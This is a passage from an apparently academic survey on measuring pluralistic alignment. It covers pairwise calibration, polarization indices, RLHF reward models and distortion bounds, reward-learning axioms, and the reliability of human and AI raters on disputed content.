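A calibrated set might include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers without losing too much calibration, but they count a reward model as an outlier only if it disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best possible one does. On the two-camp forum, even the best possible reward model disagrees with people half the time, so an outlier would have to disagree more than 100% of the time, which is impossible. The guarantee therefore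 offers no protection against extreme reward models there.

Pairwise calibration also can't distinguish a polarized population from a diverse one, because it relies on head-to-head choices. Two reward models with the rankings remove–label–leave and leave–label–remove are perfectly calibrated to a population split equally between those rankings. They are also perfectly calibrated to a population in which all six rankings are equally common, even though a third of its members would most like a label and neither model ranks labelling first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require richer data, such as full rankings.

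### Matching scores and polarization indices

Matching scores evaluate only the system, and polarization indices measure only how divided people are. The next table gives the representativeness of two assistants on three forums, with any two different rulebooks counted as equally far apart.

| Forum | Contention score among members | Assistant that copies members' shares | Assistant that always uses one camp's rules |
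|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants strict rules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two camps of 50 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten camps of 10 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.1 |

A reader can't tell the harmonious forum from the divided ones by the perfect scores alone. The last column, like system-to-people conflict, mixes the assistant's faults with the members' disagreement.

It therefore makes sense to report both kinds of measure. An evaluator could also apply the same index to the model's answers and to people's. Liu and colleagues do something similar with entropy, on a scale where 1 means that all answers are equally common. People's answers averaged 0.77. The percentages the models wrote to describe those answers averaged 0.83 to 0.87, while the probabilities of the models' own answers averaged only 0.17 to 0.51. The models overstated human disagreement when describing it and showed much less of it in their own answers.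 Entropy measures spread rather than polarization, so a polarization index would be needed to check whether a model had replaced two opposed groups with mostly moderate answers.

Pairwise calibration includes its own measure of disagreement, which is the lowest error a single reward model can achieve on a pair. This minimum depends only on how people answer. It equals the square of the minority's share, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.01 for a 90–10 split. Subtracting the error of a calibrated set of reward models from the average minimum across pairs shows how much the extra models have helped.

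### Facts, advice and binding decisions

Matching the distribution of human answers is the right goal for a model that predicts survey results, but a bad one for questions of fact. A model that matched American adults in the Pew surveys on evolution would give a false answer to nearly a third of the people who asked. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this problem for Overton pluralism by separating questions with a correct answer from those with several reasonable ones. They warn that misclassifying questions can lead to false balance, and that matching a distribution can reproduce harmful opinions simply because they are common.

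For advice, coverage is usually more useful than matching. A model that matches the population gives varied answers across thousands of users, but someone who asks once whether to report a neighbour's insulting post gets only one of them, picked by chance. A response that sets out the main reasons on each side helps more, provided it is short enough to read. Halpern and colleagues likewise say that pairwise calibration may not suit highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

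The case for matching is stronger when an assistant makes many decisions that bind everyone. If the two camps' rules are the only options, dividing the time between them in proportion to the camps' sizes gives the highest Nash product, so a perfect match is also a defensible way to share power. However, two identical posts can then be treated differently, which members may find arbitrary. And if the owner finds a compromise whose conflict with each camp is 0.2, always using it raises every member's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers the Jensen–Shannon similarity from 1 to 0. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. Santurkar and colleagues similarly described their scores in 2023 as probes for understanding models and cautioned developers against optimizing them indiscriminately.

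## Metrics based on preference comparisons: win rates, reward models and distortion

Developers mostly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and rarely train them to match polls. They also use these choices to measure alignment. If people prefer one model's answers to another's, developers usually consider the preferred model better aligned.

### How preference training works

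The standard method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score called its reward. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into the probability of a choice:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(reward of B − reward of A))

If A and B have equal rewards, the formula predicts that half of people will pick A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted share rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Developers look for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. They then train the language model to give answers with high rewards, while limiting how much it may change from the original model.

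Evaluators can score the finished model by the average reward of its answers or by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against another model. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), the leaderboard fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes and ranks the models by estimated reward.

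With only two answers, the fitted rewards depend on nothing but the vote shares:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

The difference is 0 on the two-camp forum, where the members split 50–50. It is also 0 on a forum where nobody cares about the rules and everybody picks at random, so neither the reward model nor the win rate can distinguish serious conflict from indifference. A second comparison per person can help. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking people for the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to choose.

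### The voting rule inside a reward model

Fitting a reward model to comparisons among three or more answers amounts to holding an election. Given enough comparisons and a separate reward for each answer, the model ranks the answers by Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn alternatives.

Suppose 60 forum members would most like to remove a post, then label it, then leave it up, while 40 would most like to label it, then leave it up, then remove it. Removing the post beats each of the other responses by 60 to 40, so its Borda score is 0.6. Labelling loses to removal by 40 to 60, but everybody prefers it to leaving the post up, so it scores 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks labelling first, although most members would rather remove the post. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour answers with broad support, which tends to help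 compromises but may also help bland answers.

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. This turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities an answer wins. Removal wins both of its contests, so it now ranks first and the forum's policy changes.

Adding near-copies of an answer can also change which answer wins, which is the clone problem from voting theory. Suppose a language model writes three more versions of the removal notice, and members are split evenly between any two versions. Each version of removal now has a Borda score of 0.54 and labelling has 0.52, so removal wins although nobody has changed their mind. This is a practical problem because language models produce paraphrases easily. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that Procaccia and colleagues proposed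 in 2025, which gives an answer less weight in the fitting if it has many close neighbours. They prove that the rewards then barely change when somebody adds a near-copy, provided people's choices also change little between similar answers.

### What distortion measures

Nobody can say whether removal or labelling is better for the 60–40 forum without knowing how much the members care. Distortion measures how much a method can lose by not knowing this. It uses utilities, which describe how much each person values each answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

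distortion = worst case of (highest average utility any policy could reach) ÷ (average utility the method delivers)

A distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as possible. Suppose 51 people value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while 49 people value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins a majority vote by 51 to 49, but B's average utility is 0.74, about 2.8 times A's 0.26. If the 51 people valued A at 0.01 and B at 0, the ratio would be 96, and it would keep growing as that 0.01 shrank. Majority voting therefore has no upper limit on its distortion, even if people always vote for the answer they value more.

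Real people are less consistent, and this helps. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which the reward difference is the person's utility difference multiplied by a number *β*. The higher *β* is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. With *β* = 5, the 51 people who barely prefer A pick it only 52% of the time, and the other 49 almost never do. A then gets about 27% of the votes, and B wins easily. A would win only if *β* were above about 195, when even people with a tiny preference almost always vote for the answer they prefer.

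Indecision therefore reveals how strongly people feel, but only imperfectly. With *β* = 5, a person picks the better answer 62% of the time if it is worth 0.1 more to them and 99% of the time if it is worth 1 more. The second preference is ten times as strong but moves the vote only four times as far from an even split.

Gölz and colleagues use this to show that some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With *β* = 5, every pair of answers gets a 50–50 vote, so the vote shares don't reveal which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. If there are many answers, a method that has to guess will almost certainly pick one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about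 2.5.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this value:

lowest possible guarantee = (*β* ÷ 2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*) ÷ (1 − *e*^−*β*)

If each person makes several comparisons, a more elaborate method might find the special answer by tracking which choices come from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that neither RLHF nor its main alternative, Nash learning, can do this.

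All of these ratios assume that a utility of 1 means the same for everybody, so Arrow's objection to comparing one person's satisfaction with another's also applies to distortion.

### Standard training and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, without assigning rewards to answers. If one answer beats each of the others head to head, the trained model always gives that answer. If Ann, Bea and Carl's preferences form a cycle, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the lowest bound any method can guarantee, whatever the starting model, the limit on how far training can move from it, or the choice of pairs to compare.

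Their results for RLHF are less favourable. With no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, they prove only that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's, and that for high *β* it can be about twice Nash learning's. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, February 2026) narrowed the gap between these bounds by proving that the Borda rule's distortion is at most double the lowest that any rule can guarantee. The table gives the upper bounds for several values of *β*, again with no limit on movement.

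| *β* | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF, Gölz and colleagues | RLHF, Alipour and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer limit is better only when *β* is above about 3.8. Alipour and Goyal see their result as theoretical support for Borda-style methods, including those that developers use in preference learning. Rules that use only people's first choices do much worse in their model. If there are enough answers, choosing the one that the most people rank first can lead to distortion that grows exponentially with *β*.

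Gölz and colleagues reach a much bleaker conclusion about RLHF when there is a limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. Suppose *β* is 10, and almost everybody values an excellent answer at 1, a mediocre one at 0.1 and a useless one at 0. Two people in 10,000 value the useless answer at 1 and the others at 0. The starting model hardly ever writes the excellent answer, and because of the limit, neither does the trained model. But the excellent answer is drawn for the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as either of the others.

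The mediocre and useless answers both lose almost every comparison because they nearly always face the excellent one. But the two enthusiasts give the useless answer slightly more wins, so it gets the higher reward. The trained model then gives the useless answer almost every time, although the mediocre one's average utility is 500 times as high. In examples like this, distortion grows exponentially with *β*. If developers choose the two answers in a comparison together instead of drawing each one independently, distortion may have no upper limit.

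The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Alipour and Goyal assume that every voter ranks all the answers, which amounts to comparing every pair equally often, and that the method may choose any answer. Gölz and colleagues' bleak result requires both a limit on how far training can move the model and a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the model tends to write. Developers do limit this movement, so Alipour and Goyal's favourable result doesn't cover ordinary RLHF. But a mismatch of 22,000 to 1 is extreme, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model. Their example is better read as a warning about the source of comparison data than as a forecast.

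A leaderboard has no starting model to stay close to, so the favourable result seems more relevant there. But for high *β*, the top-ranked model could still be about *β* times less useful on average than another model on the list. Gölz and colleagues also note that Chatbot Arena compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. For some uneven patterns of comparison, they find no limit on how much worse the top-ranked model could be.

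### Axioms for reward learning

Another way to judge a reward model is by whether it meets requirements that seem obviously fair. The Pareto requirement is that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must get the higher reward. The majority requirement is that if majority preferences don't form a cycle, the rewards must rank the answers in the majority's order.

The Borda rule satisfies the first requirement but not the second, the majority requirement, as the forum with 60 and 40 members shows. A developer who wants high average utility has a good reason to break the majority requirement, because in the example with 51 and 49 people it would force a reward model to put A first and reduce average utility by a factor of 2.8.

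Ordinary reward models can also violate the Pareto requirement, which is harder to excuse. A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates rewards from an answer's features. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a minimal example with one person and three answers. The answers differ in two features, which we can call politeness and accuracy, and the person cares more about accuracy. One answer is much more polite than the other two. One of those two is very slightly more accurate and less polite than the other, so the person prefers it. Two of the three comparisons are almost entirely about politeness. If the total size of the feature weights is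 limited, training puts nearly all the weight on politeness and gets the remaining comparison wrong. With several people, this error can occur without an explicit limit, because large weights increase the loss from errors on disputed comparisons.

More flexible reward models don't solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that the Pareto requirement can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Better data can help when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Training then satisfies the Pareto requirement if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the compared answers are always equally far apart, though the majority requirement can still fail. Such even coverage is an idealization, but the result suggests that developers should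 pay attention to which pairs they ask people to compare.

Sometimes no choice of weights can reproduce the members' ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that if three answers lie on a line, a weighted sum can't put the middle one first. For example, if strictness is the only feature, a linear reward model can't rank labelling a post above both removing it and leaving it up, even if every member prefers labelling.

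Nasipuri and colleagues therefore allow a separate correction to each answer's reward and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies both requirements as far as cycles allow. These corrections don't help with new answers, so the researchers also developed a method that reduces violations without them. On a dataset of people's rankings from deliberations, this method produced about 16% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry training. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require control over how developers collect the comparisons.

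### Random labellers and the worst-off group

One might also require proportional influence, so that a group with 40% of the members has 40% of the say. A model that always gives the answer with the highest reward falls far short of this, since a group of 51% can get its way every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLHF comes much closer to proportional influence if the trained model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

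If people's utilities are weighted sums of fixed features and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, the model has the same average effect on everybody's welfare as a system that answers each question by picking a labeller at random and copying that person's choice. On a forum with 60 strict and 40 lenient members, that system would apply strict rules 60% of the time. System-to-people conflict would be 0.48, compared with 0.4 if it always sided with the majority.

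A group's influence in this model is proportional to its share of the labels, which may differ from its share of the users. If strict members supplied 80% of the labels, they would have 80% of the influence. If labellers' choices are noisy, they can also pull the model further towards their own view by acting as if they cared more than they do.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several ways of combining preferences on data from 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Pooled RLHF left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random, and so did the policy with the highest average welfare. Maximizing average welfare subject to a minimum level for everybody can rule out such harm. Average welfare fell as the minimum rose, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

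The worst-off rule raises the minimum as far as possible. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this rule to groups. It fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the language model to maximize the lowest average reward of any group.

This method protects a minority that ordinary RLHF might ignore, but comparisons alone can't show which group is worst off. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of the lenient group's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged while making the strict group look far worse off. A developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group, and that choice can determine which group the method protects. Wojtowicz and colleagues use random answers as the zero point, which at least applies the same rule to every group.

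A system that can treat users differently doesn't have to sacrifice one group for another. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to systems that know which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, their method gives every group the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-off group, the best single policy for that group gave on average 1.08 times the utility of their method and 1.28 times the utility of ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are much closer to 1 than the theoretical limits for high *β*.

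*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives another argument against building one set of priorities into a model. Training on a fixed objective improves performance while that objective stays right, but leaves a worse set of answers to choose from if the priorities change.

### Does polarization predict distortion?

A high polarization index doesn't by itself mean that a method will choose badly. On the two-camp forum, polarization is at its maximum, but if strict and lenient rules are the only options, both have an average utility of 0.5, so neither choice loses anything. If 90 members instead value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other ten value A at 0 and B at 1, the Reynal-Querol index is only 0.36, but a majority vote picks A, whose average utility is about one-eleventh of B's.

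Even complete rankings don't determine how much value a vote loses by choosing one answer over another. Suppose half the members rank strict rules first, a compromise second and lenient rules last, and the other half have the reverse ranking. The polarization index for rankings is 1. If members always vote for the answer they value more, every pair is tied, and a tie-break might choose strict rules. If each member values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, strict rules have an average value of 0.5. Choosing them loses a factor of 1.6 if everybody values the compromise at 0.8, and nothing if everybody values it at 0.2.

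Two theorems connect disagreement with loss, but both show only that the loss is small when a population has little disagreement. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the loss is small if one policy can give people nearly as much utility as their own favourite answers. If everyone values their favourite at 1, the smallest gap between those two utilities is the lowest system-to-people conflict that a single policy can reach. Suppose 95 of 100 people share a favourite, the other five share a different one, and each side values the other's favourite at 0. With *β* = 5, the theorem limits the loss to a factor of about 1.09, compared with the general limit of 2.53. With a 60–40 split, it does not improve on the general limit.

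Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that copies random labellers. Its loss is small if people's preferences are close to the average preference. This bound depends on how widely preferences spread and doesn't use camps.

They also measured the loss on four datasets and compared it with the average majority margin, where the margin is the gap between the shares of people on each side of a question. The average margin is essentially the agreement index averaged over the questions a system faces. The last column is a rough calculation of the loss if every question had the same margin and everybody cared equally.

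| Dataset | Average majority margin | Measured welfare loss | Loss with equal margins and equal intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 34% |
| Answers from language models | 0.60 | 26.0% | 40% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% | 48% |
| Moral dilemmas for self-driving cars | 0.41 | 41.8% | 59% |

The loss rises steadily as agreement falls, but there are only four datasets, and the pattern is partly arithmetic, since a randomly drawn labeller is more likely to belong to the minority when people are more evenly split. The measured losses are lower than those from the rough calculation, probably because people agree more on questions where more is at stake. RLHF matches the system the researchers measured only if labellers' choices are perfectly consistent and each labeller has the same weight on every question. The percentages also measure welfare relative to random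 answers, so they can't be converted into the distortion figures above.

The pattern may not hold for other methods. A system that always follows the majority loses nothing when everybody cares equally, however close the vote. It loses a lot when the smaller side cares much more, which neither the agreement index nor a polarization index based on group sizes can detect. To predict the loss, an evaluator would have to measure how strongly each side feels as well as its size.

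Unlike the Esteban–Ray index, distortion doesn't distinguish one opposing camp of 50 from nine opposing camps of ten. The distortion ratio is 1 whether the strict members' rules are in force on the two-camp forum or one camp's rules are in force on the ten-camp forum, just as avoidable conflict is 0 in both cases when the camps' rules are the only options.

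## Measuring goals and disagreement in real data

All the scores so far need the same four inputs: who counts, what each person wants, how far apart any two goals are, and what the AI system is aiming at. For an imaginary forum we can make these up, and Kierans and colleagues invented most of the inputs in their published case studies. An evaluator working with a real population has to estimate them, often from ratings collected for another purpose.

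### Who counts

The choice of raters can change which answers count as safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans and a group of safety experts judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. They were stricter on 30%, which they called unsafe and the majority called safe, and more lenient on the other 4%.

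Aroyo and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters to compare the groups. This pool doesn't match the US population, so an evaluator who wants an index for the United States has to reweight the answers. They also dropped 19 raters for poor work, including people who gave every conversation the same label. That is sensible quality control, but it would also remove someone who sincerely found all 350 conversations harmless.

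The people a post attacks may be a small minority of any pool of raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) recommends recruiting raters from those communities and giving them fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support, because reading abuse about themselves all day harms them.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers usually summarize how far raters agree with a statistic that allows for lucky matches. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa for a fixed number of ratings per item:

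kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing ratings and with partial differences between answers:

alpha = 1 − (average difference between two ratings of the same item) ÷ (average difference between any two ratings in the dataset)

The numerator of that fraction is essentially a contention score averaged over items. But alpha was designed to check whether raters are reliable, so division counts as a defect in the data. If the two-camp forum's 50 strict members flag every post and its 50 lenient members flag none, alpha is about 0, just as it would be if all 100 members flagged posts by tossing a coin.

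Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if one answer is rare. Suppose two moderators each flag 5 posts out of 100 and never flag the same one. They agree on 90% of the posts, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, list this sensitivity to lopsided data among several criticisms of such statistics. It matters for hate speech because most posts are harmless.

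### Distance from unimodality

A different approach is to look at the shape of the ratings. If opinion has a single peak and falls away on both sides, people differ only in degree. A second peak suggests two camps. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, measure this with the normalized distance from unimodality, or nDFU:

nDFU = (largest rise between neighbouring ratings, moving away from the peak) ÷ (height of the peak)

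If the shares never rise again after the peak, nDFU is 0. On a five-point scale with shares of 40%, 10%, 0%, 10% and 40%, the steps from the peak at 1 are −30, −10, +10 and +30 percentage points. The largest rise is 30 and the peak is 40, so nDFU is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Starting from the equal peak at 5 gives the same answer.

| Share giving each rating from 1 to 5 | Chance that two random ratings differ | nDFU |
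|---|---|---|
| 40, 10, 0, 10, 40 | 0.660 | 0.75 |
| 5, 20, 50, 20, 5 | 0.665 | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 50, 0, 50, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 0.500 | 1 |

The first two rows have almost the same amount of disagreement, but only one contains two camps. Pavlopoulos and Likas say that evenly spread ratings score 1, which must be a slip, because their formula gives 0.

The last two rows show a weakness of nDFU. It uses only the order of the ratings, so the score is the same whether the camps are two steps apart or four. It also counts only the largest single rise toward a second peak, so a second camp scores lower if its ratings build up gradually over a long scale. With only two possible answers, there can't be a second peak, so nDFU is 0 even for a 50–50 split. It therefore can't measure disagreement in choices between two responses, the data developers collect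 most.

In its favour, nDFU correlated at 0.90 with the ratings of 60 polarization researchers, who judged how polarized 15 histograms looked. The Esteban–Ray index can also do well on this test. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.89 for both the best version of that index and the paper's own measure. The two kinds of correlation aren't directly comparable, and 15 histograms are too few to show which measure is best.

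### How far apart two answers are

Alpha can separate the first two rows of the table if we compute it from squared differences between ratings. But that requires assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. A rating scale only establishes that "very toxic" is worse than "toxic", not how much worse.

The numbers assigned to the options can decide which policy looks best. Suppose 60 forum members want rude posts left up, 40 want them removed, and the assistant could label them instead. Coding leaving up, labelling and removing as 0, 0.5 and 1 gives labelling a system-to-people conflict of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.4 for leaving posts up. If both camps would actually accept labels, with a conflict value of 0.2, labelling scores better than leaving posts up, even though the order of the options is the same.

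Aranda and colleagues define polarization as the least total effort needed to bring everybody to one position. Dividing their basic version by the number of people gives the lowest system-to-people conflict possible for any position on a line, which is the baseline for avoidable conflict. In their example, 20 people are at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1. If effort is proportional to distance, the best meeting point is 0.8 and the baseline is 0.26. If effort is proportional to squared distance, the best point is 0.74 and the baseline is 0.14.

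They argue that effort should grow faster than distance, because a large change of mind can feel like deserting one's group. That is plausible for politics, but they don't measure how fast effort grows. The version that matched the experts' histograms used an exponent of 1.15, which is only slightly above proportional. That exponent reflects only what experts think polarization looks like.

An evaluator can avoid some guesswork by asking members how acceptable they find every available policy, including those they wouldn't choose. The answers supply the conflict values directly. This still assumes that one person's "fairly acceptable" means about the same as another's.

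### Which groups explain the division

If a post divides its raters, we next need to know who is on each side. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried to trace division to demographic groups in four datasets. Two have few raters per item. The dataset by Kumar and colleagues has 106,035 comments with about five raters each, and the one by Sap and colleagues has 626 comments with five or six raters each. The other two are the parts of DICES, one with 350 conversations and 123 raters for each, and one with 990 conversations and about 73 raters for each. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used only the ratings of unfair bias from DICES.

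They first asked whether any grouping could explain the division over a comment. For each comment, they searched possible groups of at least three raters for the one with the lowest nDFU. In DICES, they always found a group with an nDFU of 0. In the other two datasets, some comments stayed polarized whichever group they tried, occasionally with an nDFU of 1. They call this inherent polarization and suggest that a relevant group may be missing from the small pools of raters.

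A simpler explanation is that any three raters who gave the same rating count as a group with no polarization, and with 11 raters on a five-point scale, at least three must have done so. DICES has three possible answers (no, unsure and yes), so even five raters are enough to guarantee a score of 0. Five raters are not enough on a five-point scale, because if they answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every possible group scores at least 0.5. So the finding reflects the number of raters more than a kind of division that can't be explained. It does support the paper's practical conclusion that five raters per comment are too few.

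Pooling comments to make up for this can hide how much of the disagreement is between groups. Suppose women rate one post 5 and men rate it 1, and the ratings are reversed on another post. Gender fully explains the disagreement on each post. But when the two posts are pooled, half of each gender's ratings are 1 and half are 5, so each gender looks as polarized as the whole population.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore calculate nDFU separately for each comment and average afterwards:

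group score = (average nDFU within the group − average nDFU within random groups) ÷ (1 − average nDFU within random groups)

The random groups match the real ones in size. The table lists the statistically significant results for ethnicity and gender.

| Dataset | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations | Asian 0.07, African American −0.04 | None |
| DICES, 990 conversations | Latino −0.13, white −0.12, African American 0.09, other 0.08 | Men 0.03, women −0.03 |
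| Sap and colleagues | None | Men 0.09, women −0.24 |
| Kumar and colleagues | African American 0.21 | Transgender 0.53 |

In the dataset by Kumar and colleagues, people who said that toxic comments are never a problem also stood out, at 0.30, and scores changed steadily from irreligious to very religious raters. The effect of age varied by dataset.

The signs of the scores are hard to interpret because the formula and the paper's text give them opposite meanings. By the formula, a negative score means that a group agrees more than a random group would, so the grouping explains some of the division. Regardless of sign, ethnicity and gender each matter in three of the four datasets, but most of the scores are small on a scale from −1 to 1, and the largest is based on 31 ratings. The significance test also compares each group with the mean of many random splits, so drawing more splits can make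 a trivial difference statistically significant. To find the camps, an evaluator would probably do better to group people by their answers first and then look at demographics.

The most useful result is that adding raters beyond about 20 per item does little to stabilize polarization estimates. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found this by drawing repeated samples of raters and checking how much the estimates varied. Only DICES has enough raters to test this. Twenty raters are still too few for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, 20 raters include two of its members on average, and nDFU requires at least three.

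### What majority labels and AI judges miss

Most developers keep only the majority's label. Muhumuza and colleagues examined what this discards in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three raters each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three raters saw some harm but split between "hateful" and "offensive".

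Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason raters disagreed. Raters highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed. But three raters per post are too few to tell whether a 2–1 split reflects a real minority view or one rater's mistake.

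A language model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Training on the share of raters who chose each label made no real difference, and modelling each rater separately lowered the match on disputed posts to 55%. Some gap between undisputed and disputed posts is inevitable, because the majority label on a disputed post may depend on which three people rated it.

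Developers increasingly use AI systems as raters, so it is important to know how well the systems' ratings match people's when people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests. They compared the average human preference with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship.

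| System | All 500 pairs | The 325 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.169 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.108 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.164 | 0.035 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.239 | 0.032 |
| Prometheus as judge | 0.125 | 0.078 |

On the disputed pairs, GPT-4o's scores were almost unrelated to people's average preference. The judges tested are old by now, and newer ones may do better. Even a perfect judge would score lower on these pairs, because when 13 people prefer one response and 12 the other, the average is close to a tie and a different 25 people could easily reverse it. Checking how well half of the raters predict the other half would show how much of the drop comes from the judges.

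The low correlations on the full set are harder to excuse. If a judge gives each response only one score, that score can't show that people are split, however good it is. To compute a disagreement index, an evaluator still needs people's answers, or at least a judge that predicts the whole spread of those answers and has been checked against them.

### Whether people hold the preferences they report

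An index counts every recorded answer as something a person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many answers shouldn't be counted that way. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers.

The same person sometimes gives very different ratings to nearly the same thing. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, 20% of pairs of ratings that one person gave to nearly the same thing differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, someone gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that asked for the same thing in different words. Across the PluriHarms requests that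 were equivalent in meaning, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Unstable answers inflate disagreement. Suppose every member of a large forum wants strict rules, but each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The survey then shows a 90–10 split and a contention score of 0.18, although nobody disagrees. Asking everyone twice reveals the problem, because 18% will contradict themselves. If people disagree with each other no more often than with themselves, the survey contains no evidence of division. With a real 90–10 split and the same error rate, two members would disagree about 30% of the time, while members would still contradict themselves only 18% of the time.

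Ghafouri and colleagues suggest dropping or downweighting unreliable raters. In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, since consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. This change is large but not clearly an improvement, because someone who rates every request 100 is also perfectly consistent. Filtering may therefore remove people with moderate or permissive views along with the noise, and we don't yet know whether it leads to better reward models.

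Repeating a question also can't show whether people understand it the same way. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently, and their apparent disagreement is about what the word means.

### Finding disagreement with few questions

People tire of answering repeated questions and ranking long lists. Choosing between two options is quick, but the answers can't be used to distinguish scattered opinions from opposed camps. Ouaguenouni and colleagues study an intermediate method, in which each person picks a favourite from a small random set. With three options, this takes two comparisons, first between two of them and then between the winner and the third.

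By their formula, about 960 people are enough to estimate every first-choice share among three options to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Ten options contain 120 sets of three, and the number of people needed rises to about 230,000. Longer rankings use people's time more efficiently, because ranking five options takes about seven comparisons and reveals a person's favourite in ten sets of three. The evaluator has to choose between giving many people easy tasks and giving fewer people harder ones.

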